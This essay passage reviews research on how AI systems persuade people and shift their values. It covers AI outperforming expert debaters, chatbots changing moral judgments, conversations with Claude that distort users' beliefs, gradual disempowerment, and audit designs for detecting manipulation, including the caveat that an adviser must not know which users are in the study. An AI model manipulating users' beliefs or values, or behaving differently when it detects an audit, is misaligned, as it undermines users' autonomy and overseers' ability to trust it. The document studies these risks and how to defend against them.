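Shen and colleagues present Carroll's model in their NeurIPS tutorial and ask which preferences AI should optimize when a person's preferences change, but they don't choose among the eight definitions.

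### How far AI can already move people

How easy it is to change people's minds is partly an empirical question. The best evidence so far comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere. It covers four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

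In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Software randomly assigned them to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control chat about a non-political topic, without telling them whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for them and could win up to £1,000.

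| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with the control chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 returning debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues hoped the debaters would improve as board game players had after facing superhuman programs. The debaters made more factual claims afterwards, but their gain of one point was not statistically significant. About eight hours of extra coaching didn't teach them the AI's narrow superhuman skill, although longer practice might.

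The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims (a correlation of 0.05).

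The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21p, more than three times the canvassers' increase of about 7p.

Single conversations moved people easily, but most of the effect faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations on policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The participants were also paid to chat with strangers by text, and people may resist persuasion more in ordinary life. Nobody yet knows whether the effects would build up over years of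 conversation with one system.

Policy opinions are also shallower than values. To get closer to values, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong, mostly in their early twenties, to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. One chatbot then tried to shift their judgment of four of these scenarios, and another discussed four others neutrally.

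When the chatbot argued for strictness, average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and were 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, they fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. The control ratings barely moved. Participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants hadn't noticed the attempt to influence them, though the evidence is indirect.

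These results are suggestive, but I would not lean on them heavily.

The sample is small, and a rating of one manager's conduct is not quite a moral value. The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was high and for strictness when it was low, but extreme ratings tend to become more moderate the second time anyway. The control average would hide this because it mixes high and low ratings. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this explanation.

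In both studies, researchers told the AI to persuade. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examined ordinary use, in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, employs two of the four authors. It looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, or lead users to make value judgments that aren't really their own or to act against their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but with hundreds of millions of users that still adds up to many people. Users also gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more approval than the average conversation, so training on approval might encourage such conversations.

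### Losing influence without a persuader

People might also lose influence over their own values even if no system sets out to change them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them, for example by voting, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and participation. As AI replaces that participation, both kinds of influence weaken.

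The argument bears on values mainly through culture. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that badly harmed the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. The printing press changed which ideas spread, but people still had to read, believe and repeat them. AI systems can produce ideas, select them and pass them on to other AI systems, so harmful ideas could spread without that check. They could also spread faster than people develop what Kulveit and colleagues call cultural "antibodies", such as the wariness most people now have of spam. Aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this, and Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a plausible plan that would.

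In Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, the Czech philosopher objects that such scenarios leave out resistance.

People argue about AI a great deal in 2026, and he thinks a society that argues this much would not slide into catastrophe without opposition. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the movements, conflicts and changes of public mood that have redirected earlier technologies. He borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

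This is a fair criticism of any forecast that treats decline as the default. It is a little too harsh on Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They argue that pressure in one area spreads to the others, for example when companies that profit from replacing workers use the money to influence politics and public opinion. Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would succeed, only that it makes more outcomes possible.

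Jedlička's argument seems stronger for jobs than for values. Workers who lose their jobs know what they have lost and can organize, but people whose values have shifted may see nothing to resist. He mentions reactance, the tendency to push back against pressure, but people only push back against pressure they feel.

### Why freezing values is not the answer

Human values have always changed with technology, often for the better, which is a reason against building AI to serve human values fixed as they are now. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. If an AI had locked in the values of 1700, it would have preserved the acceptance of slavery.

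Freezing human values is also a choice, and it favors some values over others. Carroll and colleagues' initial-reward definition freezes values in this way, so it would keep the converted Bob a conspiracy theorist if the AI first met him after his conversion. *The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that a fixed list of values stops fitting the world once AI has changed it. For instance, what counts as fair in a market may shift when AI systems do much of the trading. An earlier paper, *Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018), argued that alignment needs mechanisms for moral change in addition to identifying values and building them into machines.

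These replies defeat the proposal to freeze values, which supports Zeng and colleagues, but they don't show that people should welcome whatever change a superintelligence brings about. Earlier changes in values were mostly slow and came from many competing sources, so people could compare the results and sometimes reverse them. A single system that advised most of humanity could remove those protections, even if each piece of its advice were reasonable.

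### Telling learning from manipulation

A woman might talk to a superhuman adviser every day for a year and come to believe that AI systems should be allowed to vote. She may have learned something, as people did when they came to accept votes for women, but the adviser may also have manipulated her. She can't follow how it chose its arguments, so she needs some other way to tell whether it manipulated her.

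Her own approval is weak evidence, because the converted Bob approves too. Independent fact-checkers could expose the adviser's outright lies. But an adviser can also mislead by carefully choosing which truths to tell, and facts alone don't settle who should vote.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI should support human flourishing, and suggests looking at whether users consent to its influence. It distinguishes "consented guidance", in which users authorize a system to help them live up to their own deeper goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines those goals. This distinction works well for someone who asks for help to drink less, but less well for someone who had no view on machine voting before she began using an AI adviser, and who could hardly have consented to forming one.

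Sharma and colleagues ask instead whether a judgment is authentic, meaning true to the person's own values, which they think each person has to discover for themselves. An AI that substitutes its judgment for the user's can therefore disempower them even if it means well. That seems right as an ideal, but researchers often can't observe authenticity directly, which is partly why Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for distortion. They also found some actual cases, such as users who sent messages the AI had drafted and later regretted them as not really their own. After a year of advice, the woman's values may have changed along with her judgment, in which case she has lost the stable reference point that calibrated trust also needs.

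Another test is whether she would keep her new view if she learned exactly how she had come to hold it. Someone who discovers that an advertisement worked by frightening them may well change their mind. With a superhuman adviser, though, the explanation might be too complicated for her to follow, and it would probably come from the adviser itself.

People can still learn something about influence they can't follow, by asking what determined its direction. In the persuasion experiments, the researchers or their software chose which way to push, and the AI pushed that way. A participant's change of mind was therefore no evidence that the new position was better. For the woman's conversion to count as evidence, the adviser has to be more likely to bring it about if the case for machine voting is sound than if it isn't:

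$$\frac{P(\text{she is convinced} \mid \text{the case is sound})}{P(\text{she is convinced} \mid \text{the case is unsound})} > 1$$

If the adviser would convince half of its users whether or not the view is right, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a user's new belief is no evidence for the view. Being able to argue both sides is not suspicious in itself, since good teachers and lawyers can do it too. It matters whether the adviser argues for a view because of the view's merits or because training rewarded it for persuading people of that view.

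Auditors could investigate whether an AI adviser was manipulating its users' values even if they couldn't follow its arguments. They could examine whether training rewarded the adviser for changing users' minds. They could also randomly assign similar people to one of several independently built advisers, or to none, and compare their values a year later. If support for machine voting rose only among users of one company's adviser, auditors would have reason to suspect it. If support rose among everyone who got advice, the arguments might be good, or the advisers might share a bias in favour of machines. The comparison would therefore be better at detecting influence than at showing whether the influence was legitimate. Like other safeguards against deception, it would work only if the adviser couldn't tell which users were in the study.

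Requiring a long wait between the first proposal to give machines the vote and the final decision would help as well, because most of the AI's effect on policy opinions had faded within ten months. A society could also hold AI systems to human speed in political conversations, since the AI in Hackenburg's experiment lost its lead over the debaters at that speed. Both measures suit decisions that would be hard to reverse, and a society can adopt them without deciding which values are correct.

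Comparison groups and waiting periods would be much less effective against constant influence. If nearly everyone consulted the same adviser every day, there would be no unadvised group left to compare them with, and people would keep receiving its advice throughout the year-long waiting period.
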